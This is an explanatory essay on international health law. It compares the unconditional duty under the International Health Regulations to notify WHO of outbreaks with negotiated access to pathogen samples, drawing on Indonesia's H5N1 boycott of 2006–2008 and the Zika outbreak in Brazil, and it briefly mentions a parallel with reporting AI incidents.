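# Outbreak notification duties and conditional pathogen sharing in international health law, with the parallel for AI incidents

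## What international law requires: notifying outbreaks and sharing samples

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding rules of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, on detecting, reporting and responding to health risks that cross borders. Almost every state is a party, with 197 at the end of 2025. A state that finds a dangerous outbreak on its territory must tell WHO within a fixed time, and under the Regulations it is entitled to nothing in return.

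Separate treaties govern samples of the virus. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) and its Nagoya Protocol (2010), a state has rights over the genetic resources in its territory and may set terms before a foreign laboratory or company uses them. The terms can include vaccines, money or a share of later profits.

An outbreak yields two things that other countries want, a warning and samples of the pathogen, and the state of origin owes them on very different terms. We call this arrangement legal separation, meaning that the duty to warn holds whether or not anyone makes or keeps a bargain over samples. The opposite is linkage, where one side shares only if the other delivers something. To judge whether separation gets the warning out on time, we have to look at cases, which run from Indonesia's bird flu samples in 2006 to the pathogen-sharing talks of November 2026. Lawmakers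 now face a similar choice with artificial intelligence, where reporting that a system did something dangerous is separate from letting outsiders examine the system.

Two delays can be used to compare the cases. The notification delay is the time from detecting an event to formally notifying WHO. The material delay is the time from notification until others can use samples of the pathogen or its sequence data, the genetic code that a laboratory reads from it and can send by email. A government can notify WHO quickly but still be slow to share samples or sequence data, and complaints that a country "shared late" often don't distinguish between the two delays.

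### From the hospital to WHO

States have tried to hold each other to reporting epidemics since the nineteenth century. *The Multilevel Dimension of Rules-Based Disease Surveillance beyond the State* (Villarreal, 2022) traces the idea to an 1874 conference in Vienna, which planned an epidemics commission that was never created. It traces the first duty that took effect to an 1893 conference in Dresden. WHO's 1951 rules applied to a list of six diseases, including plague, cholera and smallpox, and so did not cover new ones. SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, spread across continents in 2003, and two years later WHO's member states replaced the list with a general test. A state must now notify WHO of any event that *may* constitute a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease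 and may need a coordinated response.

The procedure for reporting outbreaks is in WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, which the member states last amended in 2024. Under Annex 1, local health services must be able to report unexpected illness or death "immediately" to the level above them, which must assess the report immediately and pass anything urgent to national authorities. National authorities must be able to assess every urgent report within 48 hours. Strictly, this is a duty to have a working system, not a deadline for each event, but Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* lists it as a time limit, and reading it any other way makes little practical sense.

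To assess an event, officials use the decision instrument in Annex 2, a flow chart that WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces in full. Four diseases skip the chart altogether: smallpox, polio caused by wild-type virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. A single case of any of them means notification. For everything else, officials answer four questions:

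1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A state must notify an event if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. Officials must always apply the questions to cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, and to diseases of special regional concern such as dengue. The duty to notify can apply even when the cause is unknown, and since 2024 the annex has expressly mentioned clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause.

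The threshold for notification is low, and the annex's non-binding guidance lowers it further. Under that guidance, infections among health workers point towards a serious impact, an unknown agent makes an event unusual, and even a request for information from the foreign press is enough for a "yes" to the fourth question. The fourth question is odd because it counts the prospect of a trade ban as a reason to report, though governments have long kept quiet about outbreaks to avoid such bans.

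Once the assessment shows that an event is notifiable, the state has 24 hours to notify WHO through its National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any time. The notification must include any health measures the state has already taken. Article 6(2) then obliges the state to keep sending WHO the "public health information" it has, including case definitions, laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and the source of the risk. The later dispute with Indonesia was mainly about whether that term covers samples, and negotiators argued over sequence data between 2022 and 2024.

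If a state lacks the information to answer the chart's questions about an event, it should still keep WHO advised and consult it under Article 8. Before 2024, Article 8 used "may" instead of "should". "Should" is still weaker than the "shall" in Article 6, so a government that would rather wait can say it lacks information and treat the event as a matter for consultation.

### An invented outbreak, hour by hour

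Suppose a district hospital in a middle-income country admits nine people with severe pneumonia, two of them nurses. The hospital reports the cases to the local health office at eight on Monday morning.

| Time | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The hospital reports the cluster | Annex 1: report immediately |
| Hour 12 | The provincial office judges it urgent and calls the ministry | Annex 1: assess immediately; the 48 hours begin |
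| Hour 52 | Tests for known viruses come back negative; the ministry answers "yes" to serious impact and "yes" to unusual event | Annex 2; the limit was hour 60 |
| Hour 70 | The Focal Point notifies WHO | Article 6(1); the limit was hour 76 |
| After hour 70 | The ministry sends case counts and test results | Article 6(2): "timely", no number of hours |
| 10 days after notification | The national laboratory publishes the genome | No IHR deadline |
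| 40 days after notification | A foreign laboratory signs a contract and receives the virus | National access law and the contract |

In this example, notification is delayed by 70 hours, sequence data by ten days, and physical samples by forty days, even though no one has missed a deadline.

The ministry could have taken longer. The province called at hour 12, and the two limits together allow 48 plus 24 hours, so a notification at hour 84 would still have been on time. Neither limit covers the first 12 hours. "Immediately" has no number attached, and a provincial office that holds the report for two weeks, perhaps because its head fears the ministry, delays the notification by two weeks before either limit starts to run.

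The 24-hour notification period starts at "assessment", and the state decides when it has finished assessing. Villarreal asks what evidence could show exactly when authorities assessed an event, and there is no obvious answer. The 1951 rules were stricter here, at least on paper, because their 24 hours ran from when the health authorities *learned* of an epidemic. The 2005 revision widened what states must report, but it also moved the start of the period to a point that outsiders can rarely see.

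Now suppose the ministry calls its assessment incomplete and tells WHO nothing. At hour 90, a hospital in a neighbouring country confirms the same illness in a traveller. Article 9 obliges the neighbour, as far as practicable, to inform WHO within 24 hours, so by hour 114. WHO can also act on reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers, but it must ask the ministry's government to verify them under Article 10 rather than simply publish them. If WHO makes that request at hour 118, the government must acknowledge it and provide the information it has by hour 142. WHO must also offer to help assess the risk. If the government declines and the danger is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states.

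This indirect route matters because a government can no longer stop WHO from acting by failing to report an outbreak. But in this example it takes about twice as long as direct notification by the government, even with a traveller who falls ill early and a neighbouring country with a good laboratory.

Even a prompt notification reaches WHO and not the world. Under Article 11, WHO sends other states, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a risk. But it may not make what it learns from a notification or a consultation generally available to them unless the reporting state agrees or one of several conditions holds:

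- the WHO Director-General has determined that the event is a PHEIC;
- WHO has confirmed international spread;
- there is evidence that control measures are unlikely to succeed, or that the state lacks the capacity to carry them out;
- the scale of travel or trade calls for international control measures at once.

WHO must consult the state before releasing any information under these rules. It may inform the public only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. This confidentiality makes reporting less risky for governments, which is presumably why they accepted the duty. It also means that health ministries in other countries may not hear early even when a state notifies WHO quickly. The reporting state cannot veto a PHEIC declaration. If it and the Director-General cannot agree within 48 hours on whether the event is a PHEIC, the Director-General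 consults an expert committee and decides.

### What "unconditional" means

Article 6 does not make notification conditional on a payment, a vaccine or an offer of help, so a state cannot withhold notification until support arrives. The state may report the difficulties it faces and the support it needs in the follow-up information it sends after notifying.

The case for letting a state stop notifying WHO because others have broken their own promises seems weak, and the text of the Regulations doesn't support it. General international law sometimes lets a state answer one breach with another, but only against the state at fault. Withholding a warning from WHO would hurt every country the disease might reach, most of which had done nothing wrong.

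Article 44 obliges states to collaborate with each other, "to the extent possible", on detection, technical support, money and legislation, and WHO to assist states on request. *The Stellenbosch Consensus on the International Legal Obligation to Collaborate and Assist* (Cinà, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) explains that negotiators added the article in the second draft of the 2005 revision because many countries doubted that they could build the required surveillance systems without outside help. Fourteen scholars of international law met in South Africa in 2019 to work out what the article requires, but could not agree on specific kinds or levels of support. Cinà and colleagues conclude that most countries have not collaborated enough for every state to reach even the minimum capacities.

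The 2024 amendments added promises of help but did not tie them to notification. Article 13 now requires WHO to work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and other health products during a PHEIC. The Director-General's determination triggers this duty, and supplies are to be allocated by public health need, so a state gets no priority for reporting early. Article 44 gained new provisions on financing, many of them subject to "available resources", and a mechanism to coordinate existing funds. Developing countries had asked for a new fund but didn't get one.

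A poor state therefore has a firm duty with a deadline but only a weak claim to assistance, with no set amount or date. In practice, meeting the duty can depend on getting the assistance, because a country with no working laboratory can't assess an outbreak within 48 hours. The drafters allowed for this by giving states five years to build their core capacities, with extensions of up to four more.

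The duty to notify is firm, but Villarreal finds no sanction in the Regulations for late notification. States in dispute can negotiate, turn to the Director-General or agree to arbitration, yet no state has brought a case over a failure to notify. The one dispute he records, from around 1971, concerned countries that had imposed excessive measures in response to an outbreak. The article establishing a new implementation committee, also from 2024, requires the committee to work in a "non-punitive" manner. The remaining pressures on states to notify are embarrassment and the knowledge that WHO may hear about the outbreak from someone else.

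States may also attach reservations, or stated exceptions, if these are compatible with the object and purpose of the Regulations. When the United States accepted the 2005 text, it reserved the right to leave some surveillance and response duties to its state governments, which are responsible for them under the constitution. It also declared that it would not consider it practicable to report health risks outside its territory if doing so undermined the operations of its armed forces. Iran objected to both. Neither exception cancels the duty to notify an outbreak on American soil, although the first affects the local systems on which timely notification depends.

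### Which version binds whom

Amendments to the IHR bind every party that does not reject them in time. This procedure is much faster than ordinary treaty ratification, but it has left different states bound by different versions of the regulations.

Member states adopted the latest amendments on 1 June 2024, and they entered into force on 19 September 2025 for most parties. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the timetable, so they had until 19 March 2026 to reject the 2024 changes, which otherwise took effect for them on 19 September 2026. By late 2025 eleven states had rejected the 2024 amendments and so remained under the previous text: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them rejected the amendments because their parliaments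 had to approve them first, and they intended to withdraw the rejections afterwards.

The two versions differ little on notification. Both have the same 24-hour deadline, the same four questions and the same four diseases that states must report without applying those questions. States on the older text "may" consult WHO about unclear events, and WHO "may" share information about a state that refuses its help. The newer text changes both to "should". The older text also doesn't explicitly mention unexplained respiratory clusters, though its annex already covers events of unknown cause.

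### Who owns a virus

The Convention on Biological Diversity came out of conservation and the commercial search for useful compounds in tropical forests, not public health. For a long time a firm could collect a plant in one country, patent a drug made from it in another, and owe the first country nothing. Article 15 of the Convention recognises that states have sovereign rights over their natural resources and that national governments decide on access to genetic resources. This principle is usually called access and benefit-sharing (ABS).

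It works through two steps. *Prior informed consent* means the government agrees to the access beforehand, knowing what the user plans to do. *Mutually agreed terms* are the contract that follows, which settles what the user may do with the material, whether the user can pass it on, who may patent the results, and what the provider receives in return. An annex to the Nagoya Protocol lists possible benefits, such as upfront fees, royalties, training, joint research and technology transfer. A state can also waive consent, because the law gives it the right to set terms but does not require it to.

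The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, addresses a gap in this system by regulating samples after they cross the border, when the country of origin loses control of them. Parties must take measures to ensure that users within their jurisdiction obtained foreign material with consent and on agreed terms, and must designate checkpoints to monitor its use. A laboratory in a party country that accepts a virus without the required documents may therefore face legal consequences at home. The United States is a party to neither agreement.

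The Convention on Biological Diversity probably covers viruses. It defines genetic material as material of "plant, animal, microbial or other origin" that contains functional units of heredity, and genetic resources as genetic material with actual or potential value. A virus fits these definitions fairly well, even if few people in 1992 were thinking of influenza and some lawyers still think pathogens are a poor match for the treaty's aim of conservation. The Convention's parties have decided that it does not cover human genetic material, so a throat swab can contain a virus that is probably covered along with patient cells that are not.

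Sequence data are less clearly covered, because a computer file is not obviously "material", though some national laws include them anyway. The Convention's parties agreed in 2022 on a separate system for sharing the benefits from such data, and in 2024 on a fund to which companies that profit from the data should contribute.

Under these rules, each provider and user negotiate separately by default. That is tolerable for a plant compound with ten years of drug development ahead of it, but plainly awkward for a virus whose case count doubles every few days. The Protocol requires parties to pay due regard to health emergencies, and evidence of the effect of this duty comes mainly from the years around the Zika epidemic. The Protocol also allows specialised agreements to replace its general rules. The Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system planned under the WHO Pandemic Agreement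 is meant to be one of these, with standard terms instead of separate contracts. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), negotiators now aim to have the text ready for May 2027.

### Why the sample has a price and the warning doesn't

A vaccine maker may need the live virus to grow a seed strain. Diagnostics companies need samples to check that their tests work, and drug developers need them to test compounds. The virus stays useful for years in a freezer, and whoever holds it can choose who gets it and on what conditions. Products developed from it can earn patents and large revenues. Sequence data are valuable for similar reasons, since they are enough to design a laboratory test or begin work on an mRNA vaccine. But anyone can copy the data for free, so a state that wants terms has to secure them before it uploads the file.

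Outbreak warnings are extremely valuable to the world, but a government could get almost nothing by selling one. Villarreal calls timely outbreak information a global public good, meaning that everyone can use it at once and it is hard to keep from those who haven't paid. Buyers also can't judge what the information is worth without hearing it, a problem economists know from other trades in information, and offering to sell news of an outbreak already reveals most of it. The seller loses any remaining value once the first infected traveller arrives in another country.

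Reporting an outbreak can harm the country that reports it. Villarreal writes that governments conceal outbreaks because they fear looking incompetent, have no habit of openness at home, or expect other states to overreact. The last of these fears is reasonable. Article 43 lets states take measures that go beyond WHO's recommendations. They must justify serious interference with travel or trade to WHO, but the reporting country has already lost flights and orders by the time anyone reviews the justification.

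It is reasonable to require states to report outbreaks unconditionally while letting them negotiate the terms for sharing virus samples. But a state that reports an outbreak suffers the consequences within days, while any benefit from sharing samples comes months or years later, and only if the contract is honored and the resulting product works. A health minister deciding at hour 52 whether to call the assessment finished may well consider both, even though the law treats them separately.

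## Indonesia and H5N1 influenza, 2006–2008

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that people catch mostly from infected poultry. By June 2008 it had killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it. Indonesia found its first human cases in July 2005 and within two years had more deaths than any other country. The virus spread poorly between people, but health officials feared that a mutation could make it spread easily and start a pandemic, so they wanted to examine new strains as they appeared.

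They did this through WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance Network. National laboratories sent flu viruses to a few WHO reference laboratories, which compared them and recommended strains for vaccines. Manufacturers could then get the strains for free. For about fifty years this ran on custom, without treaties or contracts. Indonesia took part too, sending its H5N1 specimens to laboratories in the United States and Hong Kong, until it stopped. On 6 February 2007 David Heymann, a senior WHO official, told reporters that WHO had received no viruses from Indonesian patients since the end of 2006, according to CIDRAP News' *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged* (2007). (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.)

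### Why Indonesia stopped

In a medical journal article, *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (Sedyaningsih, Isfandari, Soendoro and colleagues, 2008), Indonesian officials, including the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, present the dispute as one about sovereignty, transparency and equity. The grievances they describe began before anyone mentioned a vaccine. As CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) summarises them, from April 2006 foreign scientists presented analyses of Indonesian viruses at conferences without asking or telling Indonesia, and others offered Indonesians co-authorship only when the papers were nearly finished. Under guidance WHO had issued in March 2005, its reference laboratories were to seek permission before publishing such results or passing viruses outside the network.

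In late 2006, a journalist confirmed to officials that an Australian drugmaker planned to make a vaccine from a virus Indonesia had given WHO, CIDRAP News reports. The company was CSL, according to an account on the website Our World Is Not For Sale. Indonesia had sent the virus without a contract setting out its rights, and the campaign group GRAIN writes that Indonesians would not have been able to get the vaccine. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of H5N1 samples without the consent of the countries that supplied the samples. Another cause, according to an Associated Press report on CTV News, was that a US government laboratory at Los Alamos kept data on the virus in a database open to only a handful of researchers.

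Indonesia had good reason to doubt that it would get vaccines in a pandemic, because a country that couldn't pay early would have to wait, even for a vaccine made from its own virus. In a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Infectious Disease Movement in a Borderless World* (2010), Heymann put the world's capacity for seasonal flu vaccine at 350 to 500 million doses, far less than a pandemic would require. In *Haggling over viruses* (2010), Elbe argues that treating H5N1 as a security threat made the dispute worse, because governments rushed to stockpile drugs and vaccines that were already scarce.

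Indonesia's demands changed over time. In February 2007 it pursued a deal with a vaccine company, offering samples in return for technology and expertise. It would also give WHO the samples if WHO agreed not to pass them to commercial companies. Poultry World's *Indonesia fights vaccines only rich countries can afford* (2007) reported that in March the minister demanded a new, legally binding agreement before sharing resumed. She later called for a global stockpile of drugs and for lower prices in poor countries. By September 2008 she was proposing a new WHO influenza network, with a system to track each virus and a standard contract that would give the country of origin money and other benefits.

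All of these were forms of linkage. David Fidler, an international lawyer at Indiana University, writes in the Institute of Medicine volume that negotiators could have handled viruses and benefits separately, but that Indonesia understood that keeping them together gave it leverage.

Indonesia's leverage quickly produced promises. In May 2007 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, asked the Director-General to set up an H5N1 vaccine stockpile, propose ways to distribute pandemic vaccines at affordable prices, and have standard terms drafted for sharing viruses. Indonesia agreed that month to resume sending samples, but by August WHO had received only three specimens, and those that arrived in May contained fragments and no live virus, according to WATTAgNet (2007). Indonesia then sent little until 22 February 2008, when it supplied samples it had withheld since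 August, according to Clinica's *Indonesia shares flu virus samples as crisis persists*. The exception was some samples from two fatal cases in Bali, which the press reported in September 2007. In June 2008 the ministry was again keeping all its samples in the country. That December, Supari told Reuters that the talks had made progress but that the boycott would not end until the details were settled (Rondonuwu and Davies, 2008, *INTERVIEW-Indonesia sees progress on bird flu sharing*).

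The material delay for many of these viruses was therefore many months, and for some it had no end in sight.

### Is a virus "public health information"?

Whether Indonesia was breaking the law depended largely on the meaning of "public health information" in Article 6(2) of the IHR. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) sets out two readings of the term.

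The United States read the International Health Regulations (IHR) broadly. Its delegation told the World Health Assembly in May 2007 that every country had a responsibility under the Regulations to share data and virus samples "on a timely basis and without preconditions". WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, said that countries that didn't share the virus would fail the IHR. The argument for this reading is that the Regulations exist to protect the world from spreading disease, and that WHO can't properly judge how dangerous a flu strain is without examining it. A good-faith reading would then include samples, since it would be absurd to require states to report an outbreak but let them withhold the virus. Supporters could also point to a 2006 resolution in which the Assembly urged states to send WHO's laboratories both information and biological materials on new flu strains.

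On this reading, a state must share the samples only for *risk assessment*, meaning surveillance. Vaccine development counts as *risk management*, and states could still bargain over sharing samples for it.

This argument is weaker than the US statement suggests. The Assembly's resolutions don't bind states, and the 2006 resolution asked for compliance "on a voluntary basis". A treaty's purpose can help to choose between two plausible meanings of a word, but calling a vial of virus "information" is a stretch. A duty to report cases, deaths and test results is also not absurd without a duty to share the virus, because other countries can use the reports to warn doctors, test travellers and look for cases of their own.

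The division between assessment and management is also hard to apply in practice, because laboratories can use the same isolate to study a strain and to prepare a vaccine from it. WHO's network had been passing viruses to companies for years. A promise not to pass them on without permission could address this, but WHO's 2005 guidance was already such a promise, and Indonesia believed that the laboratories had broken it.

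Indonesia took the narrow reading, which most of the text supports. "Information" ordinarily means facts and knowledge. Article 6(2) lists what states must send, including laboratory results but not specimens. Article 46 does cover "biological substances", but it obliges states to facilitate their transport for public health purposes, "subject to national law". A working draft from January 2004 would have required states to hand over "public health information, materials and samples" when they suspected a deliberate release of a dangerous agent, but the negotiators dropped this requirement. Even the 2006 resolution refers to "information *and* relevant biological materials", which suggests that the two are different.

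Some of this evidence is inconclusive. The list in Article 6(2) begins with "including", so it isn't complete. Article 46 suggests that the negotiators expected samples to cross borders, though it is subject to national law. The drafters may also have dropped the clause on samples because they thought another clause covered them. This explanation is weak, because the 2004 draft named samples separately from information, which would have been unnecessary if information included samples. The dropped clause also covered only deliberate releases, so it would not have applied to bird flu even if it had been kept. Governments knew during the negotiations that some countries had failed to share samples of SARS and H5N1, and they still wrote no duty to share them.

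The narrow reading is better. Rourke, Eccleston-Turner and Switzer (2022) agree, writing in *Sovereignty, sanctions, and data sharing under international law* that the term "clearly does not include pathogen samples". They note that some people read it to include sequence data.

Indonesia's other legal argument, based on the Convention on Biological Diversity, is more doubtful. Fidler objects that the Convention protects resources that a country has conserved and cultivated, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to eradicate it. But Indonesia did not need the Convention. A state generally controls what is in its territory unless it has agreed otherwise, and Indonesia had signed no treaty requiring it to share flu viruses. Proving a customary rule would require evidence that states shared them out of a sense of legal obligation, and there was hardly any, since the network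 had worked for decades with little reference to law.

The 2005 Regulations entered into force on 15 June 2007, about half a year after Indonesia stopped sending samples. Until then, Indonesia was at most bound not to defeat their purpose. After that date it was fully bound and still withheld samples, but no one obtained a ruling. Heymann writes that member states preferred to negotiate over the samples rather than invoke the Regulations, and Fidler thought that neither side wanted a definite answer.

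Even on Indonesia's reading, under which the Regulations require only information, it was still obliged to provide that information. Sedyaningsih and colleagues published their article, with Supari as a co-author, in June 2008. That same month, Supari said she would stop announcing bird flu deaths as they happened.

### Announcing a death and notifying WHO

H5N1 in a person is human influenza of a new subtype, so Indonesia had to notify WHO of every confirmed case. It seems to have done so fairly quickly for more than a year after the sample dispute began. In January and February 2008, while Indonesia was withholding its samples, WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2008) reported a woman's death of 10 January on 15 January, a death of 2 February on 5 February, and deaths of 10 and 15 February on 21 February. On 12 February, it reported the case of a 15-year-old girl who was still in hospital.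 WHO must have known of each case by the day it published, so notification came at most 11 days after each of these deaths.

On 5 June, Supari said publicly that the ministry would no longer announce cases promptly. She also confirmed that a girl from Jakarta had tested positive on 13 May and died the next day. CIDRAP News' *Indonesia quits offering prompt notice of H5N1 cases* (2008) noted that accounts of the new policy differed. The Associated Press reported that the ministry would confirm cases only after the media had reported them, while Reuters reported that it would publish the death toll every six months. "How does it help us to announce these deaths?" Supari asked. She wanted attention on the government's progress against the disease, and complained to Reuters that announcements sometimes brought only hurtful comments.

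American diplomats thought WHO would no longer hear of cases. In US Embassy Jakarta's *Indonesia – June 6 Avian Influenza Update* (2008), a cable to Washington, they wrote that Supari had told her staff to stop reporting confirmed deaths to WHO. According to the cable, many of her officials were surprised and disagreed, and one was writing to tell her that the law required her to inform the public as quickly as possible about infectious disease threats. The cable also reported that WHO had asked why the ministry had not announced the latest cases and had received no answer.

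A week later Heymann said that WHO's Jakarta office had received official notice that the minister would continue to notify WHO of confirmed infections. On 19 June he told Reuters that Indonesia would no longer tell the public about each new case but would inform WHO, as the Regulations required. WHO kept to this distinction from then on. He said WHO encourages governments to be open with their populations but the decision was theirs. CIDRAP News' *Indonesia confirms 2 recent avian flu deaths* (2008) reported his remarks on the day WHO said it had received official notification of two deaths.

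The 2008 cases can be used to check this. The dates below come from WHO notices, embassy cables and press reports. "By" marks the latest possible date where the exact date is unknown.

| Patient | Death | First press report | Notification to WHO | Ministry's announcement | WHO's public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy, 3 | 23 April | Not known | By 30 April | Not known | 30 April |
| Girl, 15 or 16, South Jakarta | 14 May | 5 June | By 19 June | 5 June, in an interview | 19 June |
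| Woman, 34, Tangerang | 3 June | 13 June | By 19 June | By 19 June | 19 June |
| Man, 38, Tangerang | 10 July | 17 July | By 16 July | 8 September | 10 September |
| Man, 20, Tangerang | 31 July | Early August | Not known | 8 September | 10 September |
| Girl, 15, Semarang | By early November | Early November | None known | Minister denied the case | None by 22 January 2009 |
| Girl, 9, Riau | Survived | Not known | Week of 24 November | By 9 December | 9 December |
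| Girl, 2, East Jakarta | 29 November | Not known | By 9 December | By 9 December | 9 December |

The clearest breach is the late notification of the case of the girl who died in May. Governments can often dispute when they finished assessing an event, but here one positive test was enough to require notification, and the ministry had it on 13 May. In the week of 19 June, a WHO official told CIDRAP News that official notice of the recent cases had been delayed, though WHO knew about them unofficially. The delay was therefore about five weeks, while the Regulations allow 24 hours. For the woman who died on 3 June, it was up to 16 days, counting from her death. The Associated Press had already found her case through a health official and four health workers, who spoke anonymously. The government still had not told her husband that she had bird flu, according to CIDRAP News' *Indonesian government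 mum as AP reports H5N1 case* (2008).

Heymann responded mildly to these delays, telling the Associated Press that it didn't matter if reports took several weeks "as long as the virus is known about and handled properly". The Regulations contain no such exception, and WHO's own staff in Jakarta seem to have disagreed with him. They told US Embassy Jakarta in mid-June that WHO's representative there, Subhash Salunke, would raise the 24-hour notification duty with the minister.

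Indonesia then began to act on its assurances. WHO knew of the man who died on 10 July within six days of his death, a day before the press reported it, and a WHO official told US Embassy Jakarta that the ministry had met the IHR requirement. The ministry did not publicly confirm the death until 8 September, sixty days after it happened. Salunke said in late August that Indonesia was reporting possible outbreaks within 24 hours, according to US Embassy Jakarta's *Avian Influenza* (2008). WHO issued its own notices only after the ministry had announced the cases, which the ministry did about once a month. Salunke considered the monthly schedule a success because WHO had persuaded Indonesia not to adopt a quarterly one.

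From July, at least until the autumn, the distinction between notifying and announcing described what was happening fairly well. It is also correct in law, since states must notify WHO and the Regulations limit what WHO may pass on. As a result, governments without their own contacts in Jakarta, which the Americans had, could wait two months for official confirmation of a case that WHO had learned of within days. The American embassy objected and argued that WHO should immediately tell all member states of every H5N1 case. WHO staff replied that they had to keep a case confidential on request unless it threatened other countries.

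Salunke said that WHO would publish without Indonesia's permission if it saw an international risk. That safeguard depended on WHO having enough information to judge the risk, and by the end of the year it was receiving less information. In early November local media reported that a 15-year-old girl in Semarang had died of bird flu. Staff at the ministry's research institute told American diplomats that she had tested positive, according to a December report from US Embassy Jakarta, but Supari publicly denied the case. When WHO asked about the result, the institute's staff said they weren't authorised to discuss it. The ministry had also barred WHO staff from joining investigations of suspected cases.

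US Embassy Jakarta had recorded WHO's count of Indonesian cases as 137 in September. The two cases in WHO's notice of 9 December raised the count to 139, and the two in its notice of 22 January 2009 raised it to 141, so it did not include the girl from Semarang. If the institute's staff were right about her test, Indonesia had failed to notify WHO of her case at all.

### Did the sample dispute delay the warnings?

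Indonesia's silence about H5N1 cases in 2008 can look like an extension of the sample boycott to notification, because Supari led both and both put her in conflict with WHO. CIDRAP News called the new announcement policy the latest in a series of controversies that had begun with the samples.

The timing is mostly evidence against the idea that Supari used notification, like the samples, as leverage. Indonesia had withheld samples for well over a year before the late notifications of May and June 2008, and its notifications in January and February, during the boycott, were prompt. Notification became faster again in July, although the dispute over samples was still unresolved. One would also expect her to have demanded something in return for prompt notification. She made detailed demands in return for the viruses, but the reason she gave for not announcing deaths was the country's image.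 Many governments with no dispute over vaccines have had the same motive.

Her stated reason does not prove her motives. Two years of argument with WHO may well have made her less inclined to cooperate, and there is no way to know how she would have acted without it. A WHO spokesman said in June 2008 that the conflict over viruses had not eroded the organization's ability to investigate cases jointly with the government, but that was before the ministry shut out WHO's staff.

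In practice, the boycott removed an independent source of warnings. WHO usually confirmed a case when a ministry notified it or when a WHO reference laboratory found the virus in a sample. As long as Indonesia sent specimens to the United States and Hong Kong, foreign scientists could learn of an infection regardless of what the minister said. Once the samples stayed in Jakarta, WHO depended on the ministry, the press and officials willing to talk. In the Semarang case, foreign laboratories had no sample to test.

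The Indonesian case therefore only partly supports legally separating notification from sample sharing. The duty to notify remained in force throughout a long dispute over samples, and Indonesia never openly made notification conditional on vaccines. But the samples had also provided a way to check whether the government was notifying honestly, and the law provided no substitute.

### The terms agreed in 2011

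WHO's member states settled the question of influenza samples in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. As Rourke and colleagues describe it, states should share with WHO flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic, and WHO can pass them to vaccine makers. The companies should in turn share benefits, including vaccine doses that WHO can distribute to countries in need during a pandemic. The Framework puts viruses and benefits on an "equal footing". Negotiators had already used that phrase in December 2008, when Fidler doubted that they agreed on its meaning. The Framework is not binding, and it covers neither seasonal flu nor other diseases. It also did not change the duty to notify, which applies whether or not a state sends the virus or expects any vaccine. When Rourke and colleagues wrote in 2022, no influenza pandemic had yet tested whether the promised doses would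 arrive.

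## Zika in Brazil and the evidence on delays from access laws

For much of the Zika outbreak of 2015–2016, Brazilian scientists could not legally send samples abroad, because a new law on genetic resources required them to register shipments and the government had not yet set up the registration system. Brazil made no demands in exchange for samples, unlike Indonesia, which had withheld its bird flu viruses and asked for something in return.

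Mosquitoes spread the Zika virus, which scientists first found in Uganda in 1947. It usually causes a mild fever and a rash, and it attracted little research until 2015, when doctors in north-eastern Brazil began to see many newborns with microcephaly, an abnormally small head.

### What Brazil reported, and when

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, got its first information by asking Brazil. According to PAHO's *Timeline*, Brazil replied on 11 February 2015 that the state of Maranhão had clusters of people with rashes, 45 of them in one municipality. Fourteen of 25 samples were positive for dengue, and nobody had tested for Zika. WHO's *The history of zika virus* (2016) gives 2 March as the date Brazil notified WHO of the rashes. The dates may differ because the first was a reply to a question and the second a formal notification. Brazil probably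 didn't have to notify WHO at this stage, since a mild illness that looked like dengue was unlikely to produce two "yes" answers on the decision chart.

On 26 March doctors took blood from 24 patients at a hospital in the state of Bahia, and seven samples contained Zika. According to HealthMap, ProMED, an email service for outbreak news, reported the first confirmation before the health ministry did. Soon afterwards, on 29 April, the ministry sent a state laboratory's positive tests to PAHO without waiting for the national reference laboratory, which confirmed Zika on 14 May.

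| Date | Reports to PAHO or WHO | Samples and the access law |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2015 | Brazil answers PAHO's question about rashes | Scientists send viruses abroad largely as they see fit |
| 29 April | Brazil shares preliminary positive tests for Zika | |
| 20 May | | Brazil publishes Law 13,123 |
| 9 July | Brazil reports 58 patients with neurological complications | |
| 23 October | Brazil reports 26 newborns with microcephaly | |
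| 17 November | Brazil is investigating 399 cases of microcephaly | The law takes effect |
| 30 December | The United States reports Zika spreading in Puerto Rico | |
| 1 February 2016 | WHO declares a PHEIC | |
| Early February | | Brazil has shared probably fewer than 20 samples |
| 11 May | | Brazil publishes the decree with the detailed rules |
| 28 July | | The council that oversees the law first meets |
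| November 2017 | | The online registration system opens |

Brazil's most important report was on microcephaly. Cases had begun to increase in August, and Brazil's National IHR Focal Point told PAHO on 23 October. The health ministry had learned of the increase only that month, so most of the delay occurred before the news reached the ministry. By 17 November, Brazil was investigating 399 cases in seven states, according to WHO's *Microcephaly* (2015).

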